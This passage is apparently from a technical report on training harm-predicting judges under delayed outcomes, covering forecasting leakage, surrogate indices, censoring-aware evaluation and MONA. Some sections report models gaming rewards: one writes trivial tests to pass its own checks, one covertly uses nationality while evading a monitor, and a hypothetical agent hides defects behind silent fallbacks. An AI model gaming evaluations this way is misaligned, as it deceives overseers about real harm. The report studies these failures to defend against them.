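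Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a backtest. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome, with weight w on the outcome. The squared error is then (1 − w)² times that of the honest forecast. If the honest forecast for an event that happened was 30 percent and w is one half, the leaked forecast is 65 percent, and the squared error falls by three-quarters, from 0.49 to about 0.12.

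The usual safeguard is to use only events after the model's stated knowledge cutoff, but those dates are unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 by asking it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They add that in October the press had discussed a possible visit, so the model could have guessed. A model's release date is a safer limit, because its training data can't include text written after that. Ye and colleagues used only forecast dates after their base model's release.

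Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff isn't enough to show whether it remembers the outcomes. Models also legitimately know more about the period just before their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, and four still did better on the older questions. To separate the two explanations, developers need something from outside the test, such as a second model with an earlier cutoff.

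Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that the cutoff problem greatly limits the usable training data. They suggest keeping past events that the model recalls poorly. The three-quarters figure is a reason for caution about this suggestion, because a model that can't state the outcome may still remember enough to gain from it.

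Developers training a judge want outcomes from after the base model's release, to avoid leaked answers, but they also want actions at least as old as the target horizon, to avoid fake negatives. With a 365-day horizon, the base model is already a year old by the time the first actions meet both conditions.

Training a hazard judge can partly avoid the problem of outcomes the base model has already read about. If a change was merged 100 days before the base model's release and had no reported defect by the release date, developers can leave out its first 100 days and train only on later intervals, whose events the base model can't have read about. Records like this provide training data for late hazards, and newer changes provide it for early ones.

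### Events that resolve early

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the other hazard with a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a test built in 2025 from resolved questions can include this one only if the answer is no. They compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can already know the answer only if it is yes.

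At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10 percent in another could be answered this way, counting only questions whose answer follows from the date alone. The cause is the same as when unresolved records are dropped and every recent change left in the data has a defect. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. For a judge, the same remedy means choosing records by age.

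Writing questions after the fact creates another bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset built from news articles includes the question of whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked in advance. Even weak classifiers were right more than 80 percent of the time on its binary questions. A judge's developers would make the same mistake if they took their failures from detailed incident reports and their successes from ordinary logs, because the judge could then tell the two apart by their style.

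Paleka and colleagues warn that training in date order teaches a model to forecast only over short horizons. As the model learns from each outcome, it also learns what the world looked like at that point, so its next prediction covers only a short step ahead. A judge that has just trained on last week's defect reports could similarly learn which modules are failing now, when its task is to predict what will fail in a year.

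### Choosing how long to wait

A longer window gives better labels but leaves fewer records, and all of them are older. Suppose a log covers 400 days and contains 1,000 records each of actions A and B, spread evenly over that time. The developers choose a window, keep only the records that are at least that old, and label each one by whether harm appeared within the window.

| Window | Usable records of each action | Expected harm rate, A | Expected harm rate, B | Chance of ranking A as more harmful |
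|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 850 | 5.4% | 14.3% | Under 0.1% |
| 120 days | 700 | 9.9% | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| 208 days | 480 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 50% |
| 300 days | 250 | 19.0% | 15.0% | 88% |
| 330 days | 175 | 20.0% | 15.0% | 89% |
| 365 days | 88 | 21.1% | 15.0% | 85% |

The best window is about 330 days. Waiting the full year gives more accurate labels, but the sample becomes so small that chance errors outweigh the improvement. With a window shorter than 208 days, the extra records only make the developers more confident in the wrong ranking. The best window therefore depends mostly on how long the slowest important harm takes to appear, which a developer who has never followed any records for a year won't know.

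Using one window for every record also wastes data. The Kaplan-Meier method described earlier would use all 1,000 records of each action and rank A and B correctly more than 99 percent of the time, provided the agent and the delays hadn't changed during the 400 days. A fixed window makes most sense when developers need a yes/no label or don't trust those assumptions.

Gaikwad studied the same trade-off in theory. In his model, an early label is wrong with probability ν₀e^(−βW) after a wait of W, so errors fade as developers wait, while the number of usable records shrinks in proportion to 1 − W/T, where T is the total collection time. The excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best available classifier, is then at most

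C₁ν₀²e^(−2βW) + C₂d / [n(1 − W/T)],

where n is the number of records, d measures how flexible the classifier is, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term falls with waiting and the second rises. In a simulation, the excess error was 0.068 with no wait and almost zero at the best window, which was 6 time units, and it rose again after that.

A moderate wait can beat immediate labels, but the simulation was built on the assumptions that produce this result. It also treats early errors as random flips in both directions, whereas a missing defect report can only make a bad change look good. On real advertising logs from Criteo, Gaikwad found that longer windows were always better, because that dataset already contains every label and waiting longer has no penalty.

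Waiting also doesn't make it safe to discard missing labels or count them as negative. In the simulation described earlier, both rules stayed near an excess error of 0.025.

### How much a missing report is worth

If a defect report usually comes quickly, a month without one is informative. Gaikwad measures this with effective coverage, η, the share of the information in the full labels that developers already have when the window closes. Let q be the share of labels that have arrived. If all kinds of records are equally likely to have arrived,

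η = q + (1 − q) × (share of the uncertainty that a missing label removes).

When a missing label is uninformative, η equals q, and when it completely determines the answer, η is 1. But η can be smaller than q if the records still missing are harder to predict than average.

In the earlier example, 20 percent of changes eventually produce a defect report, and a quarter of the reports arrive within 30 days. Effective coverage at day 30 is about 17 percent, which means 100 records are worth about 17 complete ones, though only 5 of the 100 have a report. If 90 percent of the reports arrived by then, 18 of the 100 would have a report, a change without one would have only a 2.4 percent chance of a defect, and coverage would be about 81 percent. In the Criteo logs, coverage was about 45 percent after 12 hours and nearly complete after 30 days.

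The Delay Complexity Dimension is d/η, where η is the coverage. Gaikwad proves that, for a certain family of problems, the number of records needed to reduce the excess error to ε grows at least in proportion to d/(ηε²), so halving the coverage doubles the data requirement. To test this, he held constant, at 50 percent, the share of labels that arrived and changed only how informative the missing labels were. The dimension fell from 42.0 to 24.3, and the number of examples needed for an excess error of 0.01 fell from 3,200 to 1,600.

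That is a useful way to think about a window, but a judge's developers shouldn't rely on the exact figures. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and most of its experiments use synthetic data. Its matching guarantee assumes that the learner already knows the probability of each outcome given that its label is missing. Developers would have to estimate this from the delay distribution, which is the hard part. Gaikwad shows that the guarantee matches the lower limit when good and bad labels are about equally common, but leaves open whether it does when one label is rare, as labels for serious defects usually are.

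### Paying for some labels early

Developers can wait longer for some labels than for others. They could rerun a year of old invoices through the new export and compare the totals, or call the customer after a month. They can't do this for every change, so they have to choose which ones to check.

Gaikwad's rule scores each record by multiplying the disagreement among several candidate judges by the probability that the label will still be missing when the window closes. Disagreement is the share of judges that predict harm times the share that don't.

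| Record | Judges predicting harm | Disagreement | Chance the label will be missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to currency code | 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 90% | 0.225 |
| Routine text edit | 1 of 10 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.081 |
| Change to the login page | 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 10% | 0.025 |

The currency change comes first. The judges disagree just as much about the login page, but users will notice a broken login within days, so the login page will get its label without extra work.

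In Gaikwad's simulations, this rule beat random choice, and at every budget he tried it beat choosing by disagreement alone or by delay alone by at least 5.5 standard errors. He estimated the chance of a missing label from the data. For defects, developers would have to use a delay model instead, because they can't see which labels are missing. A proof also shows that the batch the rule picks rules out wrong candidate judges at least 63 percent as well as the best possible batch of the same size, but ruling out candidates doesn't guarantee a lower error rate.

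If every candidate judge learned from the same early outcomes, they may all agree that action A is safe, and a rule that audits disagreements will never select it. Developers should therefore spend part of the audit budget on records chosen at random from the current policy's actions. Those records can reveal a mistake that all the judges share, and they give an unbiased estimate of the policy's harm rate, provided the audit finds the harm. Developers need to reweight the other audited records, as described earlier, before adding them to that estimate.

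## Early substitutes for late outcomes

Audits can supply only a few labels early. For the other recent records, developers can predict the late outcome from something they can already measure, such as error logs, early repairs or whether the user came back. Statisticians call this early measure a surrogate. Cancer researchers, for example, often measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. Using a good surrogate removes most of the wait, but a poor choice can make a harmful action look safer than a harmless one.

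### What makes a surrogate valid

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard criterion in 1989. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, restate it as a condition on the late outcome Y, the surrogate S, the action W and the facts X known before the action:

P(Y | S, W, X) = P(Y | S, X).

Once developers know S and X, learning which action the agent took should tell them nothing more about Y.

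S can correlate strongly with Y and still be a poor surrogate. Suppose developers use harm by day 60 as a surrogate for harm by day 365. The two are correlated because any harm in the first 60 days also counts as harm within the year. But among records with no harm by day 60, 16.6 percent of action A's and only 0.9 percent of action B's show harm later in the year. The action still helps predict the outcome once the surrogate is known, so the surrogate fails Prentice's criterion. If developers learned the relation between surrogate and outcome from an equal mix of old A and B records without distinguishing them, they would predict harm rates of 14 percent for A and 22 percent for B, while the true rates are 21 and 15 percent.

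Using several surrogates makes the criterion more plausible, because an action can affect the outcome in several ways. Athey and colleagues give the example of a school programme that raises later wages by improving mathematical, language and social skills. A mathematics test alone would miss the effects through language and social skills.

### The surrogate index

The surrogate index combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. Developers first take old records with known outcomes and estimate the average outcome for each combination of early measurements and background facts:

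μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

They then measure S on recent records and use μ(S, X) in place of the missing outcome. If chance decides which tasks get the new action and which get the old one, the estimated effect is

E[μ(S, X) | new action] − E[μ(S, X) | old action].

Suppose developers have 1,000 code changes that are at least a year old. Maintainers had to repair 200 of them within two weeks, and 40 percent of those 200 produced another defect report within the year. Of the other 800, 10 percent produced a report. The index is therefore 0.40 for a change with an early repair and 0.10 for a change without one.

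The developers now assign tasks at random to the current agent and a new version. Within two weeks, maintainers repair 20 percent of the current agent's changes and 10 percent of the new version's. The predicted harm rates are

Current agent: 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 16%

New version: 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 13%.

The new version looks safer by 3 percentage points, about 50 weeks before anybody can check.

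To train a judge this way, developers put the index value, 0.40 or 0.10, in the label column of each recent record. The judge's input is still only the goal and the action, because no early measurements exist when it scores a new action. This use requires more of the surrogate than comparing two versions of an agent does, because the judge can't learn that a feature of an action affects the late outcome unless the surrogate reflects that feature.

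The method relies on three assumptions. The two groups must be comparable before the action, which random assignment ensures. The surrogate must meet Prentice's criterion. A given early result must imply the same chance of late harm now as it did in the old records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. Developers can't yet test the last two assumptions, because no record contains both the new action and its late outcome.

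### How a surrogate can mislead

Either untestable assumption can reverse the comparison between the two agents.

| | Current agent | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index estimate | 16.0% | 13.0% | −3.0 points |
| True harm if the new version skips currency tests | 16.0% | 17.5% | +1.5 points |
| True harm if early repairs now remove most defects | 10.6% | 11.3% | +0.7 points |

Skipping currency tests causes harm that the surrogate doesn't capture. The new version makes fewer obvious mistakes, so maintainers make fewer early repairs. But currency bugs rarely surface within two weeks, and harm among the new version's unrepaired changes rises from 10 to 15 percent. The two versions would be equally harmful at 13.3 percent, so a fairly small hidden effect is enough to make the index favor the wrong version.

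The relation between early repairs and later harm can also change. If maintainers start inspecting every change thoroughly in its first two weeks, a change they repaired might have a 5 percent chance of later harm, compared with 12 percent for one they left alone. In the old records used to fit the index, repaired changes were the more likely to cause later harm, so the index still rewards the version with fewer repairs.

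A hidden common cause of the early and late outcomes can also bias the index. Users with plenty of free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to stay for a year, so an index learned from their records will exaggerate how much a rise in this week's use improves retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this can happen even when the action affects the late outcome only through the early ones. An action can then raise early engagement and lower retention while the index predicts an improvement. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases with hidden causes, but it requires a different set of assumptions.

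The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example of a treatment that improved the surrogate but worsened the outcome. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats had a higher risk of death, and they prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The trial's researchers first gave patients a drug and kept only those whose irregular beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients either to continue on encainide or flecainide or to take a placebo.

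Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results in 1991 in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The irregular beats did indicate risk, but suppressing them with these drugs made patients more likely to die.

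### Surrogates compared with long-run results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California. A randomised trial in Riverside followed 5,445 people for nine years and found that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set those long-term results aside, learned the index from 13,725 people in three other places and applied it to Riverside's first six quarters. The resulting estimate was 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's effect faded.

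This is an impressive match, but somebody using the method in 1990 wouldn't have known to wait six quarters. The index gave 1.1 points with one quarter of data and 4.2 with three. The full data also showed that comparability didn't hold exactly. When Athey and colleagues dropped that assumption, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points. When they dropped Prentice's criterion instead, the range was −18.6 to 12.4. Much of the apparent precision therefore came from the assumptions.

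Netflix tested a simpler index, which used only early values of the outcome itself, on far more experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with measured effects after 63 days, for 1,098 test versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. The index's result (better, worse or no significant difference) matched the 63-day result about 95 percent of the time. Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79 percent were also significantly better at 63 days, and none was significantly worse. They included 65 percent of the versions it would have launched based on the 63-day results.

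The 95 percent figure makes the index look better than it was. About 79 percent of versions had no significant effect at 63 days, so always answering "no difference" would have agreed about 79 percent of the time. The paper's percentages are also slightly inconsistent. It reports no significant effect for 86.5 percent of the index results, which would limit agreement to about 92.5 percent. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, and two months is short compared with the delays in software defects.

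Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53 percent more of the shorter tests. That trade is sensible when a mistake means missing a better recommendation algorithm, but less attractive when it means accepting code that corrupts invoices. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), a follow-up by Netflix researchers, compares rules for deciding what to launch by estimating the total long-term gain each would have produced across 123 past tests. A new early metric did better than the existing one, and Netflix has since computed it for 257 tests.

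Google's experience with advertising is less reassuring. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how users respond to different numbers of ads on search pages. More ads raise revenue at first, but users gradually learn to ignore them. To measure this learning, the researchers showed two groups different ads, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked came from what they had learned. According to a blog post, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), this work led Google to cut advertising on mobile devices by 50 percent.

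Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues gathered 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities for *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), the most useful recent survey of such evidence. Most participants thought an effect rarely changes direction between the short and long run, but the paper also lists some clear reversals.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality signals, including one against clickbait, for some users | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
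| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher than in the comparison group after a year |

Effects can also grow without changing direction. In an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, effects after one year could be more than twice as large as after two months. Statistical methods that estimated the long-term effect without using the random assignment were often wrong, sometimes even about its direction.

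Reversals are rare partly because companies usually stop clearly bad experiments early, which leaves few of them in long-run data. Participants also found that a metric's early value is often hard to improve on as a surrogate for its later value. They made exceptions for rare, one-time events and for radical product changes. Defect reports are rare events, and a new agent can be a radical change, so a judge's developers should expect less from this simple approach than Netflix did.

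Participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than from ordinary user records, because random assignment removes hidden common causes. But this requires at least as many long experiments as there are early measurements in the index. A company that has followed only three agent versions for a year couldn't learn reliable weights for ten early measurements.

### Why training can break a valid surrogate

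Sigerson and colleagues describe how a company can make a surrogate unreliable by optimizing for it. Suppose past experiments that raised activity on day 7 also tended to raise it on day 60. A team could then notify all users every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise, but the increase would not come from a better product, so the past relation between day-7 and day-60 activity would no longer hold.

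The same can happen when developers train an agent on the index from the earlier example. The index depends only on early repairs, so training rewards anything that makes them less frequent. If the agent learns to hide errors behind silent fallbacks, the early-repair rate might fall from 20 to 2 percent while the defects remain. The index would then fall from 16 to 10.6 percent, but true harm would still be 16 percent. Developers couldn't detect the problem from the old records, just as they couldn't when fallbacks made the delay correction described earlier fail.

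Before training, code that needed few early repairs was usually good, because the agent had no reason to make code look clean by other means. Prentice's criterion holds for a particular set of actions, and training adds new ones. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks without purchases. They suggest adding time spent on the website as another surrogate, which helps until advertisers optimise for that as well.

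Some evidence suggests that a surrogate index can guide a policy successfully. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers should receive an offer, and judged them by revenue over 18 months. Rules based directly on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing practice. Rules based on a surrogate index performed similarly to rules based on the true 18-month outcome, although Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power. A rule that picks customers also has far less freedom than an agent that writes code, so it has fewer ways to exploit a flaw in the index.

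### Predicting the result of an unfinished attempt

A language model can also produce the early substitute. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, predict whether a coding agent's attempt will pass its final tests while the agent is still working. A judge model compares several unfinished attempts at the same task using a checklist written for that task and stage, with items such as whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing. The score is a weighted average,

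s = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ,

where rₖ is the score on item k and wₖ is its weight. The checklists draw on lessons from earlier attempts with known results, so the method resembles the surrogate index in learning from finished records and applying the result to unfinished ones. The score only has to rank attempts at the same task correctly, so developers can't read it as a probability of success.

Yao and colleagues used these scores to decide which attempts to continue on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. With eight candidates per task, the model Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 67.6 percent. The best alternative, which judged finished attempts, solved 63.4 percent. Random choice solved 58.6 percent and perfect choice 76.2 percent. Scoring attempts after only 20 steps gave 64.8 percent and used about 15 percent as many tokens as the best alternative. A judge model that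 looked for generic warning signs, using the fixed list of behavioural features from Wang and colleagues' critic without the trained critic, solved 58.4 percent, no better than random choice.

Yao and colleagues also used early scores as a training reward. They stopped each attempt after 40 steps and never ran the final tests during training, although they had used test results from older attempts to write the checklists. The trained model solved 51.6 percent of new tasks, compared with 49.7 percent for a model trained on the final test results and 44.5 percent before training. The 1.9-point difference between the two trained models could be due to chance, since the margins of error don't include variation between training runs. Early scoring is still useful because it matched training on final test results while using 52.7 percent fewer tokens.

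However, the scores matched the test results only loosely. During training, the successful attempt scored higher than the failed one in 60.9 percent of 21,938 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. On older, held-out attempts, the figure was 72.9 percent. Yao and colleagues say the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they attribute the gap partly to changes in the agent's behaviour during training.

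This method shortens a wait of minutes or hours, not months. Passing the tests is itself an early substitute for working in use, and the invoice change could have passed every test. Only 0.3 percent of the checklist items Yao and colleagues analysed concerned risks outside diagnosis, implementation and validation. A high score is therefore weak evidence about harm that appears half a year later.

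For late harm, developers could instead use a forecasting model, like those in the previous section, to estimate the probability of a defect report by day 365. The model would receive the change and everything that had happened by day 30, and its estimate would serve as a provisional label. This is a surrogate index that accepts text as input, and it relies on the same assumptions. Developers would also need mature records to check the forecasts. In the Freeciv experiment described earlier, a judge trained on a strong model's answers learned to overvalue early leads, and forecasts of late defects could pass on a similar bias.

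### Rewarding good steps instead of outcomes

Process supervision rewards how the agent works instead of the outcome, much as Chai and colleagues did with their forecasting model. An overseer rates each step, such as a line of reasoning or a new test, so training doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add a restriction on what the agent learns from those ratings. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards of all the steps that follow. An agent can therefore learn to do something now that makes a later evaluation easier to fool. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, makes each step maximise only

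rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where s is the current situation, a is the agent's next step, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on better tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better code. Both methods used the same ratings for each step, so rating the process was not enough to prevent the cheating.

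In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used the summary to make a decision. Farquhar and colleagues made nationality a perfect guide to the correct decision, but told the model not to use it and had a monitor check the summaries. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and the monitor missed this. With MONA, the model did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

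The result most relevant to outcome-trained judges is that the hidden use of nationality returned when Farquhar and colleagues switched to basing approval on actual outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result to approve the summary. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. They also warn against letting a prediction market supply the approval, because traders might spot the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward.

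A judge trained on outcomes has the same weakness as those traders, since it can reward silent fallbacks. Using mature records to teach overseers what to look for seems safer. After the currency complaint, for example, an overseer could start asking for tests in a second currency, and the agent would get credit for writing them, not for avoiding complaints. But if developers kept revising that guidance to match the agent's latest outcomes, they would gradually bring back the incentive they were trying to remove.

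MONA reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues point to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. A similar case in software might be a restructuring whose benefits only become clear after a year. But the overseer's approval doesn't have to be perfect. In a simple grid world, agents still learned the intended behaviour from fairly noisy approval when they could plan a few steps ahead, though they cheated again when they planned too far ahead.

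The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step. If developers treat a whole code change as one step, an agent can hide an error inside it and still win approval, so they need steps small enough for the overseer to check. Flattery in a single reply is another example. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, feedback given after a simulated outcome reduced this kind of problem. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless prefer foresight to hindsight for very capable systems, because hindsight can reward long plans that no overseer understands.

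The MONA paper says the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, when developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. It recommends MONA where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitoring to find them all. Serious defects that stay hidden for months seem to fit that description.

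## Testing a judge before all outcomes are in

Developers have to decide whether to trust a judge before most of the late outcomes are in, whichever correction or substitute they choose. They usually train the judge on some of the records and score its predictions on the rest. When outcomes are delayed, this test can favour the worse of two judges, because the test labels are as incomplete as the training labels.

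### Why a held-out test rewards the bias

Suppose developers hold out equal numbers of 60-day-old records of actions A and B and label the unresolved ones "no event". One judge has learned the day-60 harm rates, 5.4 percent for A and 14.3 percent for B. Another gives the correct probabilities of harm within a year, 21.1 percent for A and 15.0 percent for B. The table shows both judges' expected scores on the day-60 labels and on the outcomes a year after each action. Lower Brier scores and higher AUCs are better.

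| Judge | Brier score, day 60 | Brier score, day 365 | AUC, day 60 | AUC, day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the early rates | 0.087 | 0.159 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Correct for one year | 0.099 | 0.147 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the day-60 labels, the biased judge wins on both measures. By day 365 it ranks actions worse than a coin toss would.

Scoring only the records whose labels have arrived can also bias the result (Prati and de Faria, 2026, *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*). Prati and de Faria instead count each unresolved record using the model's own probabilities until its label arrives. In their experiments, this corrected recall (the share of real cases that the model flags) in some real settings, but only partly corrected precision (the share of flagged cases that are real). The remaining bias depends on how well calibrated the probabilities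 are, which is a serious problem for a judge with an early-outcome bias. If the judge gives A a 5.4 percent chance of harm, each unresolved record of A counts as 5.4 percent of a harm, so the estimate largely repeats the judge's own prediction.

### Replaying the past

In a historical replay, developers pick a past date, rebuild the records as they stood on that date and train a judge on them, using the labelling rule or correction they plan to use now. The judge then scores actions taken in the following weeks, and the developers compare its predictions with the outcomes, which have since had time to arrive. With a 365-day horizon and three months of test actions, the replay date has to be at least 15 months ago.

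Rebuilding the records means removing every defect report filed after the replay date. In a replay dated 30 days after the invoice change, that change goes into training without its bug report. The judge's base model also has to predate the replay date, or its training data may include the outcomes.

Research on software defect prediction shows how misleading a test can be when it ignores dates. *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2015) compared two tests on a Cisco project and six open-source projects. The first, cross-validation, split the code changes into ten random parts and predicted each part from the other nine. This let a model learn from changes made after the one it was predicting, and from defects that nobody had found yet. The second test used only information available on the prediction date.

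The model's precision ranged from 55.5 to 72.0 percent under cross-validation, but from 18.5 to 59.9 percent in date order. On the Cisco project, precision fell from 55.5 to 18.5 percent. On Linux, recall fell from 49 to 4 percent, so the model missed nearly all the buggy changes.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from label delay, because cross-validation also gives the model future code to learn from. Tan and colleagues got more direct evidence by leaving a gap between the training and test periods, so that more defects in the training data could surface. Precision rose by 14.4 percentage points for one project with a gap of 0.2 years and by 15.5 for another with a gap of one year. The gap also made the training data older, which should have hurt the model if it had any effect, so the more complete labels probably explain the improvement.

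Later studies found smaller errors. Song and Minku, in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, studied live monitoring on 13 software projects, with a fixed wait before a code change counts as clean. The length of the wait usually had little effect on a model's estimated performance, but the effect was sometimes large. It seldom changed which of several models scored best.

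Song, Minku and Yao (2023), in *On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures*, repeated the study for tests run on a project's past records. Estimated and true performance always differed by less than 3 percent, with a median difference below 1 percent, and even a 15-day wait gave valid results. This is evidence against worrying too much about delay, but it depends on a long history. In such a test, 15 days is only the minimum wait, and most changes are much older. If a project makes changes at a steady rate for five years, about 4 percent of the usable changes (those at least 15 days old) are less than 90 days old. For an agent released 120 days ago, the figure is 71 percent.

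The finding that rankings seldom change may also mislead developers who compare a version of an AI judge that corrects for delay with one that doesn't, as they will often want to do. Early labels favour the uncorrected version, as in the table above.

Even today's records may not contain every outcome. Song and Minku cite a study of 20 Apache systems in which typically a third of the defects introduced in one version were found only in later versions. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) reports that missing security labels mostly show up as "no defect" and seem to cluster in certain code, so a uniform correction is unlikely to fix them. Tan and colleagues dealt with missing outcomes by leaving out the newest 1.5 to 6.2 years of changes in the open-source projects. Developers of a current AI agent can't leave out years of recent work, so a replay tests a way of building judges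 on an older agent's work and is weaker evidence of how well today's judge will do on today's agent.

### A Brier score that allows for censoring

To use more recent records, developers can apply the IPCW weights described earlier to the test score. For a horizon t, the score is

BS(t) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of an event by t and yᵢ is 1 if the event came by then and 0 if it did not. A record whose event came at age u ≤ t gets the weight 1/G(u), where G(u) is the probability that a record is still under observation at age u. A record followed to t without an event gets 1/G(t), and a record censored before t gets zero.

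The table shows this score for three judges on the earlier example, which has 100 records and a true harm rate of 24 percent by day 180. Each judge gives the same probability to every record.

| Predicted harm rate | Ordinary Brier score, unresolved counted as safe | IPCW Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.151 | 0.197 |
| 18% | 0.148 | 0.186 |
| 24% | 0.151 | 0.182 |

The ordinary score is best for the judge that predicts 18 percent, the rate in the incomplete labels, while the IPCW score is best for the correct judge. But the IPCW score relies on the same assumptions as IPCW training. If unhappy users leave early and the weights don't account for it, a judge trained with those weights can pass the test because the test has the same error.

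### Checking calibration at each horizon

A judge can be accurate about early harm and badly wrong about late harm, so developers should check its probabilities separately at each time after a change that matters. For example, they could follow 500 interface changes and 500 changes to financial calculations for 180 days and check the judge's probabilities at several points in that period.

| Type of change | Predicted by day 30 | Observed by day 30 | Predicted by day 180 | Observed by day 180 |
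|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 4% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Financial | 2% | 2% | 4% | 15% |

The judge is perfectly calibrated at day 30. By day 180, it predicts 20 defect reports about financial changes, but 75 arrive. It also ranks the two types of change in the wrong order for the day-180 outcomes, so its AUC falls from 0.59 at day 30 to 0.38 at day 180.

A single ranking score can hide this. Concordance combines events at all ages, and recent records contribute only early events. If the developers add 9,000 changes that are 30 days old, half interface and half financial, the judge correctly orders about 66 percent of the comparable pairs containing one change of each type. Almost all of these pairs come from the first 30 days, so this respectable-looking score mostly reflects early events. Ranking scores also don't depend on the size of the probabilities, so dividing every harm rate by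 ten would leave concordance unchanged.

When some test records are censored, the observed rates in such a table should be Kaplan-Meier estimates for each group. These estimates are unreliable at any age that few records have reached.

### How much late harm a clean record rules out

Serious harms may be so rare that the test records contain none. If the true rate by the target horizon is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent records followed to the horizon is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on p:

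p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 records without a harm, but only 300 have reached the horizon. The bound is 3/300, or about 1 percent. Dividing by all 10,000 would give 0.03 percent, but that bound holds only for harm that appears by the age every record has reached. To rule out a late-harm rate above 0.1 percent, the developer would need about 3,000 harm-free records that had reached the horizon.

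Younger records help if the delay distribution is known. About 26 percent of the harms that A causes within a year appear by day 60, so if this harm had the same delays, each 60-day-old record would count as roughly a quarter of a mature one. If the other 9,700 records were 60 days old, the full set would be equivalent to about 2,800 mature records, and the bound would be about 0.11 percent. But if the harm comes from a bug in a year-end tax report, the young records may provide no evidence about it, in which case the bound goes back to 1 percent.

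Records that share a cause also provide less evidence. If the 300 mature records come from 12 repositories, and a fault would affect either all of a repository's records or none, the developer has only 12 independent observations and the bound rises to 22 percent. The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed each harm.

### Bounds on when an event will arrive

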